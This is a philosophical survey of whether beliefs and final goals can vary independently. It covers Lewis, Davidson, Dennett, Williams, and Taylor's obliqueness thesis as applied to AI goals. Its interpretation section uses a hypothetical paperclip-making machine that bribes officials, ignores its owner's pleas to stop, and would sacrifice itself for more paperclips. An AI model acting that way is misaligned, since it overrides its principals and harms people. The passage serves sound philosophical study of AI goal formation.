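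Broome's proposal can also describe someone whose moral beliefs change what she wants. Suppose a voter gives a probability of 0.7 to the view that only people's welfare matters, and 0.3 to the view that animals' welfare also matters. A plan to make meat cheaper would have a value of 10 on the first view and −20 on the other. She expects a value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so she slightly favours the plan. If a book then persuades her that the two views are equally probable, without teaching her anything new about meat, she expects a value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 and opposes the plan.

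Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept his proposal, because their disagreement is about whether the goodness of an outcome ultimately depends on what people want. Humeans think it must, while anti-Humeans think it does not and that the voter can come to oppose the plan through her beliefs alone.

### Changing the measure of desire

Others keep Lewis's equation but question how he measured desire. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that an anti-Humean can escape Lewis's argument by adopting a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it would be evidence for. In Price's example, his aunt's death is evidence of a healthy economy, but causing her death would not improve the economy. On this causal measure, his desire for her death has a strength of 1/2, the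 probability that it would be good. If he learned that she had died, both would rise to 3/4. So learning A can change how much an agent wants A, and Lewis's argument no longer works in its original form.

Byrne and Hájek suggest two other ways to escape the refutation. It may apply only to extremely idealised agents, or decision theory may not be a rich enough language to express the anti-Humean view. Either would also limit what the theorem could show about actual minds.

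Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that the causal escape mostly fails. Suppose an agent is certain how things depend on her acts but not how they will turn out. On one standard version of the causal theory, supposing that she performs an act is then equivalent to learning that she does, so Lewis's argument works again. A second version fails for similar reasons. A third survives, but Williams thinks it gives terrible advice. In one example, the devil flips a fair coin a huge number of times. A player goes to hell if every flip lands heads and otherwise gets two sweets, while anyone who refuses to play gets one sweet. On some theories of "would", it is true that the coin would not land heads every time, so the third version gives no weight to the possibility of hell and recommends playing.

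Williams finds a different gap in Lewis's argument, which assumes that an agent could learn any claim and nothing else. Williams does not find it obvious that someone can always take in a piece of information without changing any of her views about what is good. An anti-Humean might say that some of the states Lewis reaches by applying Bayes' rule are impossible for a rational mind.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject the premise that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the strength of a desire for A is often understood as how much the agent would welcome the news that A. A man who is almost certain that he will survive the day is not thrilled to hear that he will, though he would be devastated to hear that he won't. As A becomes certain, its value on this measure approaches the value of a statement that could not have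 been false, such as "either it will rain or it won't". Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that Lewis's argument is unsound, but they still reject his equation because of the example of the friends overboard.

Lewis defended the premise by considering possibilities so detailed that each includes a complete account of what is good. How much an agent values such a possibility should not depend on her own moral beliefs, since the possibility already specifies which moral beliefs are true. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that each possibility would then have to include a claim about its own goodness, and that an anti-Humean need not believe in such claims.

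They also argue that the numbers measuring an agent's desires can shift while the agent ranks all outcomes as before, much as mountains' heights above sea level would change if the sea rose, but their order would not. This suggests that the desire-as-belief thesis was a poor choice of target, because it equates a probability, whose scale is fixed, with a measure of desire whose zero point is partly a matter of convention. A belief could strongly influence what someone prefers without its probability matching any such measure.

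### When "good" depends on the agent

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof and look for anti-Humean views that it doesn't rule out. Lewis assumes that for each outcome A, the claim "A is good" has the same content for every agent at every time. If its content depends on the agent's state of mind, the proof fails, because a change in her probabilities may also change that content. For instance, on a view that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, a woman who says that the bridge is good means that she approves of it. When her friend's remark changes her state of mind, it may also change what she would mean by "good".

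Lewis had seen this possibility and thought it made things too easy, because for any agent at any moment, one can almost trivially find some claim whose probability happens to equal the strength of her desire. Hájek and Pettit reply that "an easy victory is still a victory", and that established moral theories make the content of "right" vary in a principled way. For example, some consequentialists say that the right act for a person is the one with the best results according to her own probabilities, so the content of "this is right" changes as she learns.

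These two examples have different consequences for free recombination. If "good" means "what I approve of", an agent who cares only about counting sand can truly believe that counting sand is good. The belief and the desire still go together, but any goal is open to her, because her attitudes determine what the word applies to. Hájek and Pettit suggest that this kind of link may not offend the spirit of Hume. If "right" means "best by my own probabilities" and *best* has a fixed meaning, such as producing the most happiness, then any agent who must want to do what she believes is right must want to produce happiness. A sand-counter could not believe that an act was right in this sense without wanting to do it, even if it added nothing to the count.

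### Desires that every agent would have

Campbell reconstructs another reason Lewis had for rejecting Price's proposal. On Lewis's analysis, the proposal reduces to V(A) = P(G, given A), where G is the claim that something objectively good happens. Since G is the same for all rational agents, they would all ultimately want the same thing. Lewis called this view "Desire by Necessity". He wrote that it was "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough", but not the right form, because he was looking for one on which equally rational people with the same evidence could still want different things. Campbell replies that Price need not accept the analysis, since what counts as good could vary from agent to agent. Campbell also reports that Lewis described Desire by Necessity as comparatively simple and unproblematic and did not try to refute it. He presumes that Lewis thought it had no real chance of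 being true.

Defenders of free recombination most need to refute this view. Suppose every possible agent, like the voter, wants things to go well and uses its moral beliefs to work out what that involves. Two agents with all the same factual and moral beliefs would then always want the same things, and no agent could share the voter's beliefs and care only about sand. Yet they could all satisfy the two principles Lewis used against the desire-as-belief thesis, by obeying Bayes' rule and choosing whatever has the highest expected value. Free recombination would then be false even though every agent satisfied Lewis's principles, so his theorem does not establish free recombination.

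The voter's wish for things to go well does not come from any belief, but that doesn't matter. It also wouldn't matter if the creatures that cannot ignore pain had always disliked it.

Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, has since argued against the view, which he identifies with Broome's proposal. He shows that, except in trivial cases, it cannot hold together with three other conditions he considers reasonable, so a defender would have to give up one of them. Bradley and Stefánsson think Broome's proposal can be saved if the content of a claim such as "the world is good to degree 10" changes as an agent learns. They add that the underlying ranking of outcomes could stay fixed, so an objectivist about the good could accept this change.

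Even if Desire by Necessity is consistent, that is no evidence that it is true, since decision theory equally allows a population in which one agent ranks outcomes by how well fed people are and another by how much sand it has counted. Lewis's theorem excludes a much narrower view, that the strength of every desire equals, or nearly equals, the probability of a fixed claim that its object is good. Nagel and McDowell never proposed this. If the saver's belief about his old age, or the host's view of her guest, could not occur without some desire, however weak, free recombination would be false and Lewis's theorem could not be used to defend it.

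## The view that beliefs and goals can only be attributed together

Nagel and McDowell tied particular desires to particular beliefs, but interpretationists think the connection is more general. They hold that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them, and that an interpreter can't assign someone beliefs without also assigning desires. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, contrasts this with realism. To a realist, whether a man believes that there is milk in the fridge is like whether he has caught a virus, an objective fact about his insides that other people can often guess. To an interpretationist, it is more like whether he has style or talent. Dennett thinks both views are partly right, because beliefs are objective but only someone who uses a certain strategy for predicting behaviour can detect them.

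If interpretationists are right, there may be combinations of beliefs and goals that no good interpretation could assign to anyone. Nobody could then have those combinations, so free recombination would be false even if no single belief ever produced a desire.

### One act and many explanations

In a review, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz gives an example of behaviour that an interpreter can explain with different combinations of beliefs and desires. An enemy throws a rock at Sally, who lives before the invention of language, and she jumps out of its path. The obvious explanation is that she believes the rock is coming towards her and wants it not to hit her. But jumping would also make sense if she believed the rock was flying away, wanted it to hit her, and thought that jumping aside would magically make it turn round. More observation helps less than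 one might expect, because if she also ducks when someone throws a spear, the interpreter can add that she wants the spear to hit her and thinks ducking attracts spears.

The interpreter could reason as follows:

1. Record what Sally can perceive and how she moves.
2. List the pairs of beliefs and desires that would make those movements a good means to what she wants.
3. Reject pairs containing beliefs that her evidence gives her no reason to hold.
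4. Reject pairs containing desires that it would make no sense for her to have.

The last two steps rely on the principle of charity, the assumption that Sally is largely rational and that an interpreter can see the point of most of what she wants.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) used the principle to explain how people could understand a completely unknown language, a task he called "radical interpretation". If a speaker shouts "Ionlay!" whenever a lion appears, he may mean that there is a lion, or he may mean that there is a cow and mistake lions for cows. The interpreter has to know what he believes to work out what the word means, and has to know what the word means to work out what he believes. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly right about his surroundings and then work out the meanings. He thought that a belief could be ascribed only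 against a large background of other beliefs, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* explains. He also thought that understanding other people's speech always involves radical interpretation, even when they share a language.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked a wider question: given every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves and what light and sound reach him, what does Karl believe, desire and mean? Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means, not how anyone could find this out. He imagined an interpreter who knew them all only to dramatise that question.

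Lewis proposed six constraints on the answer. Two bear most directly on goals. According to the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should provide good reasons for his behaviour, and ideally whatever he does should have the highest expected utility among his options. According to the Principle of Charity, Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire, with allowances for his evidence and training. Lewis thought that Davidson relied too much on language. He preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first, from all his behaviour, treating speech as just more behaviour, and then turn to meanings. His method therefore applies equally to an agent that never speaks.

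### From what no one could assign to what no one has

Lewis thought that the principles of charity implicitly define belief and desire, so that nothing counts as a system of beliefs and desires unless it more or less conforms to them. This gives charity a stronger role than that of good advice that sometimes leads interpreters wrong. If a supposed combination of beliefs and desires violates the principles badly enough, there are no beliefs and desires for an interpreter to detect.

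Lewis's version of charity is demanding about the desires an interpreter can attribute to Karl, the person she is interpreting. It says that some common system of basic values must yield approximately her desires, given her beliefs, and approximately Karl's desires, given his beliefs. Suppose that both want to be healthy, but she takes medicine while Karl wears a charm because everyone he trusts has told him that charms cure fevers. The principle makes sense of his desire for the charm by crediting both of them with the same basic values and different beliefs.

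Without the word "approximately", Lewis's constraints would imply that any two agents with the same beliefs have the same desires. This would rule out free recombination as thoroughly as Desire by Necessity, the view that all rational agents ultimately want the same thing. Lewis included the word because upbringing can change basic values as well as beliefs. Karl, for example, may have learned to like raw eel. Lewis did not say how far Karl's values could differ from ours before Karl no longer had desires at all. Lewis also described the constraints as a common-sense theory of persons. Such a theory is well confirmed for human beings, but applying it to every possible mind requires a further argument.

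Davidson went further about beliefs and concepts, arguing that no one could ever be in a position to judge that other people's beliefs or concepts were radically different from their own. It does not follow that nobody has radically different ones, unless having a belief is a matter of being interpretable. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* points out that Davidson usually asked what belief is from the standpoint of a radical interpreter. A realist would object to that starting point.

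McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that ascribing beliefs does not require charity. If it did, he says, the traditional doubts about whether the external world or other minds exist would never arise, which is absurd. One could extend the argument to desires. If every interpretable person had to love the good, nobody could seriously wonder whether her own deepest aims were worthless, but people do. The extended argument is not decisive, because people can seriously wonder about things that turn out to be impossible, as Euler did about fifth powers.

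### A man who wants a saucer of mud

G. E. M. Anscombe (1919–2001) gave the best-known example of a desire that no one can make sense of. In *Intention* (1957), she imagines a person who says, "I want a saucer of mud." When asked what for, he says that he doesn't want it for anything and just wants it. His listener suggests possible reasons, such as that he likes the smell, that it reminds him of somewhere, or that he would like to have something to call his own, but he rejects them all. Anscombe thinks we can then no longer understand what he means by saying that he wants it.

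Her explanation is that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good" (quoted in Bond 1981, *On Desiring the Desirable*). She adds that this good must really be one of the many forms of good, though the object need not have it. On this view, a man could want mud because he wrongly thinks it cures gout, since health is a form of good, but he could not want it simply because it is mud.

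Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations* explains how Anscombe's test works. We keep asking a person what he wants a thing for until he describes it as desirable in a way that makes further questions pointless. If a farmer wants to buy a Jersey cow because any farm like his could do with one, it would be absurd to ask what good it is to have something one could do with. Anscombe applies the test only to acts that come from reasoning. Someone who sticks out his tongue at his hostess because he feels like it has no reason and doesn't need one. So a man who scoops up mud on a whim is not a counterexample to her view, but an agent that calculated every step towards a goal would have to pass her test.

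Gosling doubts that the questions stop where Anscombe says. He imagines a tourist looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. The tourist is baffled when asked what the good of breakfast is. He may agree that breakfast is pleasant and keeps one going through the morning, but he had never thought of this, so it can't be why he set out. Gosling suggests that health and pleasure may be in the same position as breakfast. We don't ask why people want them, because we are used to people wanting them.

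He also describes someone for whom breakfast has "a considered priority for its own sake", and who is scandalised when anyone asks what good it is. This person can't answer the question, but he uses breakfast as his standard for judging whether other things are good, so his behaviour is reasoned.

Anscombe's man seems unintelligible partly because all we know about him is one sentence he said. A joke or a misunderstood word would explain that sentence better than a desire for mud. But suppose he moves house to be near a riverbank, compares saucers, turns down an offer of clay, and goes without dinner to keep his mud from drying out. Each act makes a joke or a misunderstanding less plausible, while a desire for mud still explains what he does. We would still find him very strange, but we could say what he wants.

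### Interpreting a maker of paperclips

An interpreter would have far more evidence about the paperclip maker, a machine that buys steelworks, bribes officials, and predicts and plans better than any human.

Dennett's strategy for predicting behaviour applies directly to the machine. An observer could try to predict what the machine will do from its physical make-up, or from what it is designed to do, as most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. If both are too difficult, the observer can adopt the "intentional stance". This means treating the machine as a rational agent, working out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense.

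Dennett's list of basic desires includes survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. He says that bizarre and harmful desires, like false beliefs, need "special stories" to explain them. But he also applies the intentional strategy to a chess computer, which avoids taking a knight because it doesn't want to lose its rook. Keeping a rook is not on his list. The special story for the paperclip maker might be that engineers rewarded it for making paperclips until it cared about nothing else.

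Other interpretations of the machine predict its behaviour less well. If it wanted money, it would not spend its last coin on wire. If it wanted to please its owner, it would stop when she begged it to. It doesn't want to survive for its own sake either, since it would have itself melted down whenever this produced more paperclips. Buying a mine and bribing an official have nothing physical in common, but an observer who assumes that the machine wants paperclips can predict both. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett argues that such patterns are really there because they impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", despite countless physical disturbances. On his version of interpretationism, the paperclip maker is a highly intelligent agent with a very odd goal, which is possible according to the orthogonality thesis.

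Robert Williams requires more of an interpretation. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, he notes that you could be interpreted in any number of ways, including as having an overwhelming ambition to count the grains of sand in the Sahara. To a first approximation, he thinks the correct interpretation is the one that best accounts for how you are disposed to act, given your experience. He distinguishes two accounts of "best". On the structural account, only the pattern of an agent's attitudes matters, such as whether she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the available option she most wants. This allows a basic desire for a saucer of mud, or complete indifference to what happens on future Tuesdays. On the substantive account, which Williams accepts, it also matters how well the agent responds to good reasons. Since there is no good reason to have a basic desire for mud, an interpretation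 that assigns one is worse in that respect.

But the correct interpretation only has to be better than its rivals. Pautz says that Williams's theory minimizes irrationality but does not rule it out. Much irrationality may remain, as in Williams's example of Sarpek, an alien "Klingon" with a depraved moral code. Sarpek cares about honour and purity, and blames a woman called Theresa for her kindness. Perhaps his upbringing was so misleading that it justifies his moral opinions, though not his blaming her. Williams argues that Sarpek is then bound to be unreasonable somewhere, and that no interpretation makes him more reasonable than the one on which he holds repugnant views about right and wrong.

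The same comparison could support the view that the paperclip maker wants paperclips. Even if that goal is unreasonable, the machine has it unless another interpretation both explains its behaviour and makes it more reasonable. Its excellent predictions make such an interpretation harder to find. For example, it could be interpreted as wanting people to be happy and wrongly thinking that paperclips will make them happy. This would make its goal more reasonable but its beliefs much less reasonable, because it predicts people's feelings better than they do.

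It is also unclear what reasons a machine has for desiring anything. Pautz notes that Williams says less about reasons for desire than about reasons for belief, and suggests that reasons for desire may come partly from feelings. Sally, for example, has a reason to want the rock to miss her because being hit would hurt. If reasons for basic desires all came from feelings, a machine that felt nothing would have no more reason to want anything else than to want paperclips. Williams (2021) says in *The Metaphysics of Representation* that predictions about an alien mind would require an account of alien rationality, which no one yet has. Charity may therefore restrict the goals of very alien minds less than it restricts ours.

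### Whether charity restricts goals or only their fit

These versions of interpretationism differ on whether charity only requires an agent's goals to fit its beliefs and actions or also restricts what those goals can be.

Interpreters identify odd goals all the time, which is a reason to require only fit. People can understand that a collector wants every stamp from one small country without seeing the point of it. They can then predict which auctions he will attend and what he will sell to pay for the last stamp. If they also had to find his goal worthwhile, they would sometimes have to choose a worse prediction over a better one. On this view, Lewis's demand that Karl approximately share our basic values looks like a sensible rule for interpreting neighbours, who usually do share them.

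The case for restricting content is that fit alone leaves far too many interpretations open. Lewis proves this in *New Work*. He groups together possibilities in which an agent has the same evidence and behaves the same way throughout. How well an interpretation fits depends only on the total probability it gives to each group and the average value within it. An interpreter can therefore change the probabilities and values inside a group without affecting the fit, as long as the total and the average stay the same.

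To apply this to the paperclip maker, suppose that it has the chance to make a million paperclips and that there are some distant creatures it will never observe. The table gives the probability and value of each outcome under two interpretations.

| If it makes the paperclips | It wants paperclips | It wants to delight the creatures |
|---|---|---|
| The creatures are delighted | 0.1, value 10 | 0.5, value 20 |
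| The creatures are not delighted | 0.9, value 10 | 0.5, value 0 |
| Expected utility | 10 | 10 |

Making no paperclips is worth 0 on both interpretations. If the creatures' delight would grow in proportion to the number of paperclips, the same option is best on both interpretations in every choice between numbers of paperclips the machine will ever face. The machine's excellent predictions don't help us choose between the interpretations, because they never concern the creatures. Williams describes another rival, on which an agent is indifferent to everything outside a bubble of space and time around it. Anyone who says that the machine's final goal is paperclips, everywhere and for their own sake, is relying on something besides fit.

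Lewis concluded that interpreters must also presume that some things are more likely than others to be believed and desired, but these presumptions need not be about what is good. One of his examples is the presumption that people want a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday. This rules out contrived goals, but wanting paperclips is not contrived. Charity about beliefs can then rule out the interpretation involving the distant creatures, because the machine has no evidence that paperclips delight them. An interpreter who presumes that goals are fairly simple and beliefs fairly reasonable can therefore reject the rivals to the paperclip interpretation without asking whether paperclips are worth wanting.

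Those who think that goals must be good in some way can reply that wanting paperclips for their own sake is as unreasonable as believing in the creatures without evidence. Williams thinks there is something crazy about a basic desire for mud, and that this fault is deeper than the one in commonplace false beliefs. If the machine's desire and belief were equally unreasonable, neither interpretation would be better. Lewis (1983) holds in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that when the best interpretations tie, an agent's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the interpretations conflict. There would then be no fact about which of the two things the machine wants.

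If wanting paperclips were the worse fault, the machine's final goal would be to delight the creatures. An interpreter could likewise treat any other odd goal as a respectable goal combined with a superstition that no evidence could refute. Strictly speaking, the orthogonality thesis would then be false, since no agent would have paperclips as its final goal. But the machine would be equally intelligent, by Bostrom's definition, and would make just as many paperclips.

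### Beliefs and desires as inner states

A realist would say that none of this matters, because a person could have beliefs and goals that no interpreter could identify, just as a person can have a virus that no doctor could diagnose. On one common picture, a mind stores sentences in an inner code. To believe something is to have a sentence for it in one store, and to desire something is to have a sentence for it in another. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that these sentences get their content from their relations to things in the world, not from any standard of rationality. If he was right, a sentence meaning that there are many paperclips could be in either store, whatever else the stores contained, even if no interpreter could make sense of the result.

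Ned Block's imagined machine Blockhead supports the realist up to a point. It has the same dispositions to respond as some thinking being, but it looks up each response in a gigantic table. Most people think that it has no beliefs or desires. A Blockhead that made paperclips would pass Dennett's test, so perhaps the test should also consider what happens inside. Williams responds by assigning beliefs and desires to inner states according to their overall role, still choosing whichever assignment makes the agent most rational. Pautz observes that Williams develops the theory in detail but gives no master argument for tying belief to rationality in this way.

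Lewis made a different concession to realism in his postscripts. He came to think that an interpreter should find the best scheme for a whole kind of creature and apply it to each member. For example, a certain hardware state in one model of pocket calculator might be the state of having 6099241494 in register 17. A defective calculator of that model in that state has the number in the register, even though the state no longer plays its usual role. Similarly, Karl might desire fame even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire. He could then have beliefs and desires that together made no sense of his behaviour.

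This allows some freedom to recombine beliefs and goals, but Lewis insists that such cases must be exceptional. It also gives little of this freedom to a paperclip maker that is the only one of its kind, since the scheme for its kind could be based only on the machine itself and the ways it might have been.

Pautz has an example that counts against both Williams's theory and the simple realist picture. All her life, Sally has had a certain brain state when she saw lions, and it has made her run away. One day a pebble causes the state, and she reaches for the pebble. If the state has its usual content, she secretly and briefly believes that there is a lion in front of her. Pautz finds this incredible, because nothing she experiences or is disposed to do has anything to do with lions. If he is right, moving inner states does not always move the beliefs with them, just as putting a duplicate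 of part of Ann's brain into Ben's skull might not give him her knowledge.

The realist's reply also covers only minds that have a separate state for each belief and desire. Pautz imagines another Sally, whose neural network has no such separate states, and he thinks she could still have many beliefs and desires. A realist who wanted to show that she could keep her beliefs but care only about paperclips would have no separate states to recombine, and would have to explain how her whole network could change.

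## The view that learning changes goals

Pautz's second Sally has a neural network with no separate states for her beliefs and desires, so whatever changes her beliefs may also change her desires. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor argues that intelligent agents in general are somewhat like this, in that they do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and goals that stay the same.

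Taylor's view lies between two others. One is the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which combining a goal with intelligence is no harder than achieving the goal. The other is the "diagonality thesis", on which final goals converge as intelligence increases. She formulates it after reading the philosopher Nick Land, but rejects it because the standard theories of ideal rationality leave goals open, as the two walkers with opposite feelings about rain illustrate. On her own "obliqueness thesis", greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without making all agents want the same thing. She doesn't claim to prove this. She guesses that the truth is about three degrees away from diagonality, but admits that it is unclear what the number would measure.

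### Goals about things that do not exist

Someone who writes down an agent's goal usually lists the states the world could be in and gives each a value. The list depends on the agent's ontology, meaning what it takes to exist. Taylor argues as follows:

1. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies.
2. The natural way to state a goal is in terms of some ontology.
3. Nobody has a satisfactory general method for carrying a goal over from an old ontology to a new one.
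4. So an agent's goals will tend to vary with its intelligence.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental or clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them. The agent then has to settle what its goal means before it can plan.

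Suppose a machine's only final goal is that a certain marble statue should exist. At first, it models marble as continuous stuff and the statue as one lump of it. Then it learns that the lump is a collection of atoms with a lot of space between them, and that the collection changes whenever the surface weathers or a restorer fills a crack. The machine could now understand its goal in several ways.

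| What the machine now wants | Restorers gradually replace the atoms | A thief swaps the statue for an exact replica | A thief takes the statue and feeds its cameras a perfect picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original atoms, in place | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| That arrangement of atoms, with an unbroken history | No loss | Loss | Loss |
| Any such arrangement in that place | No loss | No loss | Loss |
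| The same images from its cameras | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| A continuous lump of marble | Impossible anyway | Impossible anyway | Impossible anyway |

Under the machine's old goal, a replica was a loss because it was a different lump, so the unbroken history looks like the best translation of that goal. But if the thief replaced every atom in one night, working from one end of the statue to the other, the machine would have to decide how fast a replacement can be before it breaks the history, and the old goal doesn't settle that.

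Under the last row, a machine that is certain continuous marble is impossible values all outcomes equally, so it has no reason to do anything. But if it leaves one chance in a million that the new physics is wrong, it will choose every act for its results in the case where its old model was right. A highly intelligent agent could thus keep a goal about something that almost certainly doesn't exist, though it would behave very strangely.

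### Translating an old goal

De Blanc tried to make translation systematic. In his models, the world is in one of a limited number of hidden states. Each act moves it from state to state with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain observations. He looks for two maps, one that matches every state in the new model with one or more states in the old one, and one in the other direction. The best pair gives the closest match between the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe and what its acts will do. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the map's probabilities.

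De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end, though one could argue, with some stretching, that it should stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it thought. His program tried ten random starting points and found several solutions. The best one matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The right end therefore kept a value of 1, and every other place had a value of 0.

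This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached an end of the corridor. If it had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give that place a value of 1 and the new middle place a value of about 0.5, even though the old goal had never covered the middle place. Nothing about the corridor makes this translation right or wrong.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. He doesn't discuss another problem, which is that the method compares only what the agent can do and observe. If the machine's old model had no state for being deceived, a fake that responded like the statue to everything the machine could do would count as the statue. De Blanc wanted to avoid goals defined by an agent's own perceptions, as AIXI's are, but his method partly brings back that problem.

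Taylor knows this work and finds it unsatisfying, though she says she would change her mind if someone found a good solution. She thinks paperclips seem most relevant to an agent of roughly human intelligence and become less natural to care about as an agent's understanding of the world improves.

Defenders of orthogonality have a good reply when the goal concerns everyday objects. A machine that knew quantum physics but couldn't tell which arrangements of matter were paperclips could not make any. Any planner that deals with steelworks and offices has to know how atoms make up ordinary things, whatever its goal, just as a chemist still has to know which liquid to drink. So an intelligent agent would already have most of the knowledge it needs to restate its goal in terms of physics. And if Putnam is right that people's thoughts about water concern a particular substance whether or not they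 know its chemistry, an agent that wanted water before it learned chemistry already wanted H₂O, and learning chemistry changed only its beliefs about that goal.

Some cases remain unclear, such as whether a paperclip-shaped molecule counts as a paperclip when it could never hold paper. An agent might decide this differently after a century of physics, and Taylor can fairly call that a change in its goal. But whichever way it decides, its goal will be very close to the old one, and it will be no nearer to caring about people.

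The reply fails when nothing in the agent's new beliefs corresponds to its old goal. Suppose an agent's only goal is to protect immaterial souls, and it comes to think that there are none. It could protect people's memories and characters instead, or their living bodies, but a patient in a permanent coma may have only a living body, and nothing in the old goal favours one over the other. Taylor suspects that goals like this might make even the weak form of the orthogonality thesis false. But Yudkowsky's version already excludes goals that nobody could work out how to achieve, such as protecting souls in a world without any.

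### What logical induction leaves open

Taylor's next argument starts from the fact that no real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, which orthodox decision theory ignores. An ideal reasoner who knows how to calculate π already knows its 87,653rd digit, but anyone else has to calculate it, and until then might sensibly give a 10% probability that it is a 7. The orthogonality thesis is about agents at every level of intelligence, so Taylor thinks people should test it on a model of limited reasoning.

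Taylor uses logical induction, a procedure that gives a probability to every statement in a mathematical language and revises the probabilities day by day. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) treats each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Computer programs trade the shares while a slow process of deduction produces theorems. The prices form a "logical inductor" if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

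Every price must then settle, because if one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. Prices of provable statements approach a dollar, and prices of refutable ones approach zero. But any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some statements undecidable, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The prices of those statements settle strictly between zero and a dollar.

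Logical inductors seem to offer the division between beliefs and goals that Taylor denies. All logical inductors working from the same axioms end up agreeing about what those axioms prove or refute, much as intelligent agents might come to share their beliefs. They can disagree forever about undecidable statements, as agents might differ in their goals.

Taylor accepts that lasting differences count against the diagonality thesis, but points out that it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable, and that learning changes the prices of undecidable statements too. Suppose that neither A nor B is decidable, but that A provably implies B. If a share in A costs 70 cents and a share in B costs 40, a trader can sell the first and buy the second. If A is true, she owes a dollar and receives a dollar, and if A is false she owes nothing. Either way she keeps at least 30 cents, and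 she can repeat the trade each day until the prices move. One logical inductor might settle at 30 cents for A and 50 for B, and another at 60 and 90, but none can settle at 70 and 40. So learning affects even the prices on which logical inductors differ.

Taylor applies this to goals by imagining adding symbols to the language for how good various outcomes are. The procedure would change its judgements about these symbols over time as it made those judgements more consistent. She also notes that an agent's beliefs can play the same role as its values in explaining its choices, which makes her doubt that an agent would revise its beliefs but not its values.

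How much this shows depends on whether an agent has to represent its goal as something uncertain. Logical inductors have no goals, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their procedure is not a method for making decisions. An engineer could keep the goal outside the market by fixing a formula that counts paperclips and using the prices only to estimate its value. The estimates would improve with learning while the formula stayed the same. People often seem uncertain about what is worth wanting, so Taylor's model may suit them better than it suits a paperclip maker.

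The model also describes the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day, and the whole sequence would still be a logical inductor, because the procedure has unlimited time to recover. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the model about how far an agent's judgements would move in any particular year.

The engineer still faces a difficulty if the formula's result depends on an undecidable statement. Two machines with the same formula could then settle on different probabilities and act differently forever. An observer might well say they had different goals, and learning would have helped produce the difference. The engineer could avoid this by fixing the machine's starting probabilities in advance and having it update them by Bayes' rule. But Taylor reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried for some time to find a Bayesian version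 of logical induction, without success.

### Noticing that two cases are alike

People who think hard about their values often revise them. Taylor's third argument is that they do so partly because they notice symmetries. For example, a woman may refuse to enter a machine that would rebuild her exactly from different atoms, because she believes she has to keep the same atoms to survive. If she learns that two atoms of the same kind in the same state are physically indistinguishable, she may stop caring which ones she has.

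Another of Taylor's examples concerns torture and specks of dust. Most people feel that torturing one person for fifty years is worse than any number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. But suppose it would be worse to torture a thousand people almost as badly, and worse again to hurt a million people slightly less than that. If every such step makes things worse, enough steps lead to a vast number of people with specks in their eyes, which is worse than the torture. Anyone who accepts every step therefore has to give up the original feeling.

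Taylor doesn't defend this conclusion. She observes that views of this kind are more common among people who have thought about the issues longer, and she expects a superintelligent agent to find further symmetries. She also finds it hard to see how such a change could be a new belief that serves an unchanged value.

She gives no figures for how common the views are. Even if she is right, people who spend years on such puzzles may have cared more than most people about consistency from the start, and they read one another's work.

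The woman's preference rested on a distinction that physics doesn't contain, so hers is another case of ontological change. But the difference between torture and a speck of dust is real, and a person who insists that no number of specks could outweigh torture has made no mistake about the world. A Humean can say that people revise this feeling because they already want to treat similar harms alike, as Sinhababu's principle about reasoning and desire would lead one to expect. An agent without that desire might notice the same pattern and be unmoved. For example, a machine that cared only about paperclips made on Tuesdays could see that Wednesday's hold paper just as well and still not care about them.

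### Intelligence that evolved

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* uses a recent argument from biology to reach a similar conclusion. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", which casts doubt on the idea of brilliant agents with bizarre goals. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its disgust is also a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. Its vision picks out dangers and opportunities and filters out most other things.

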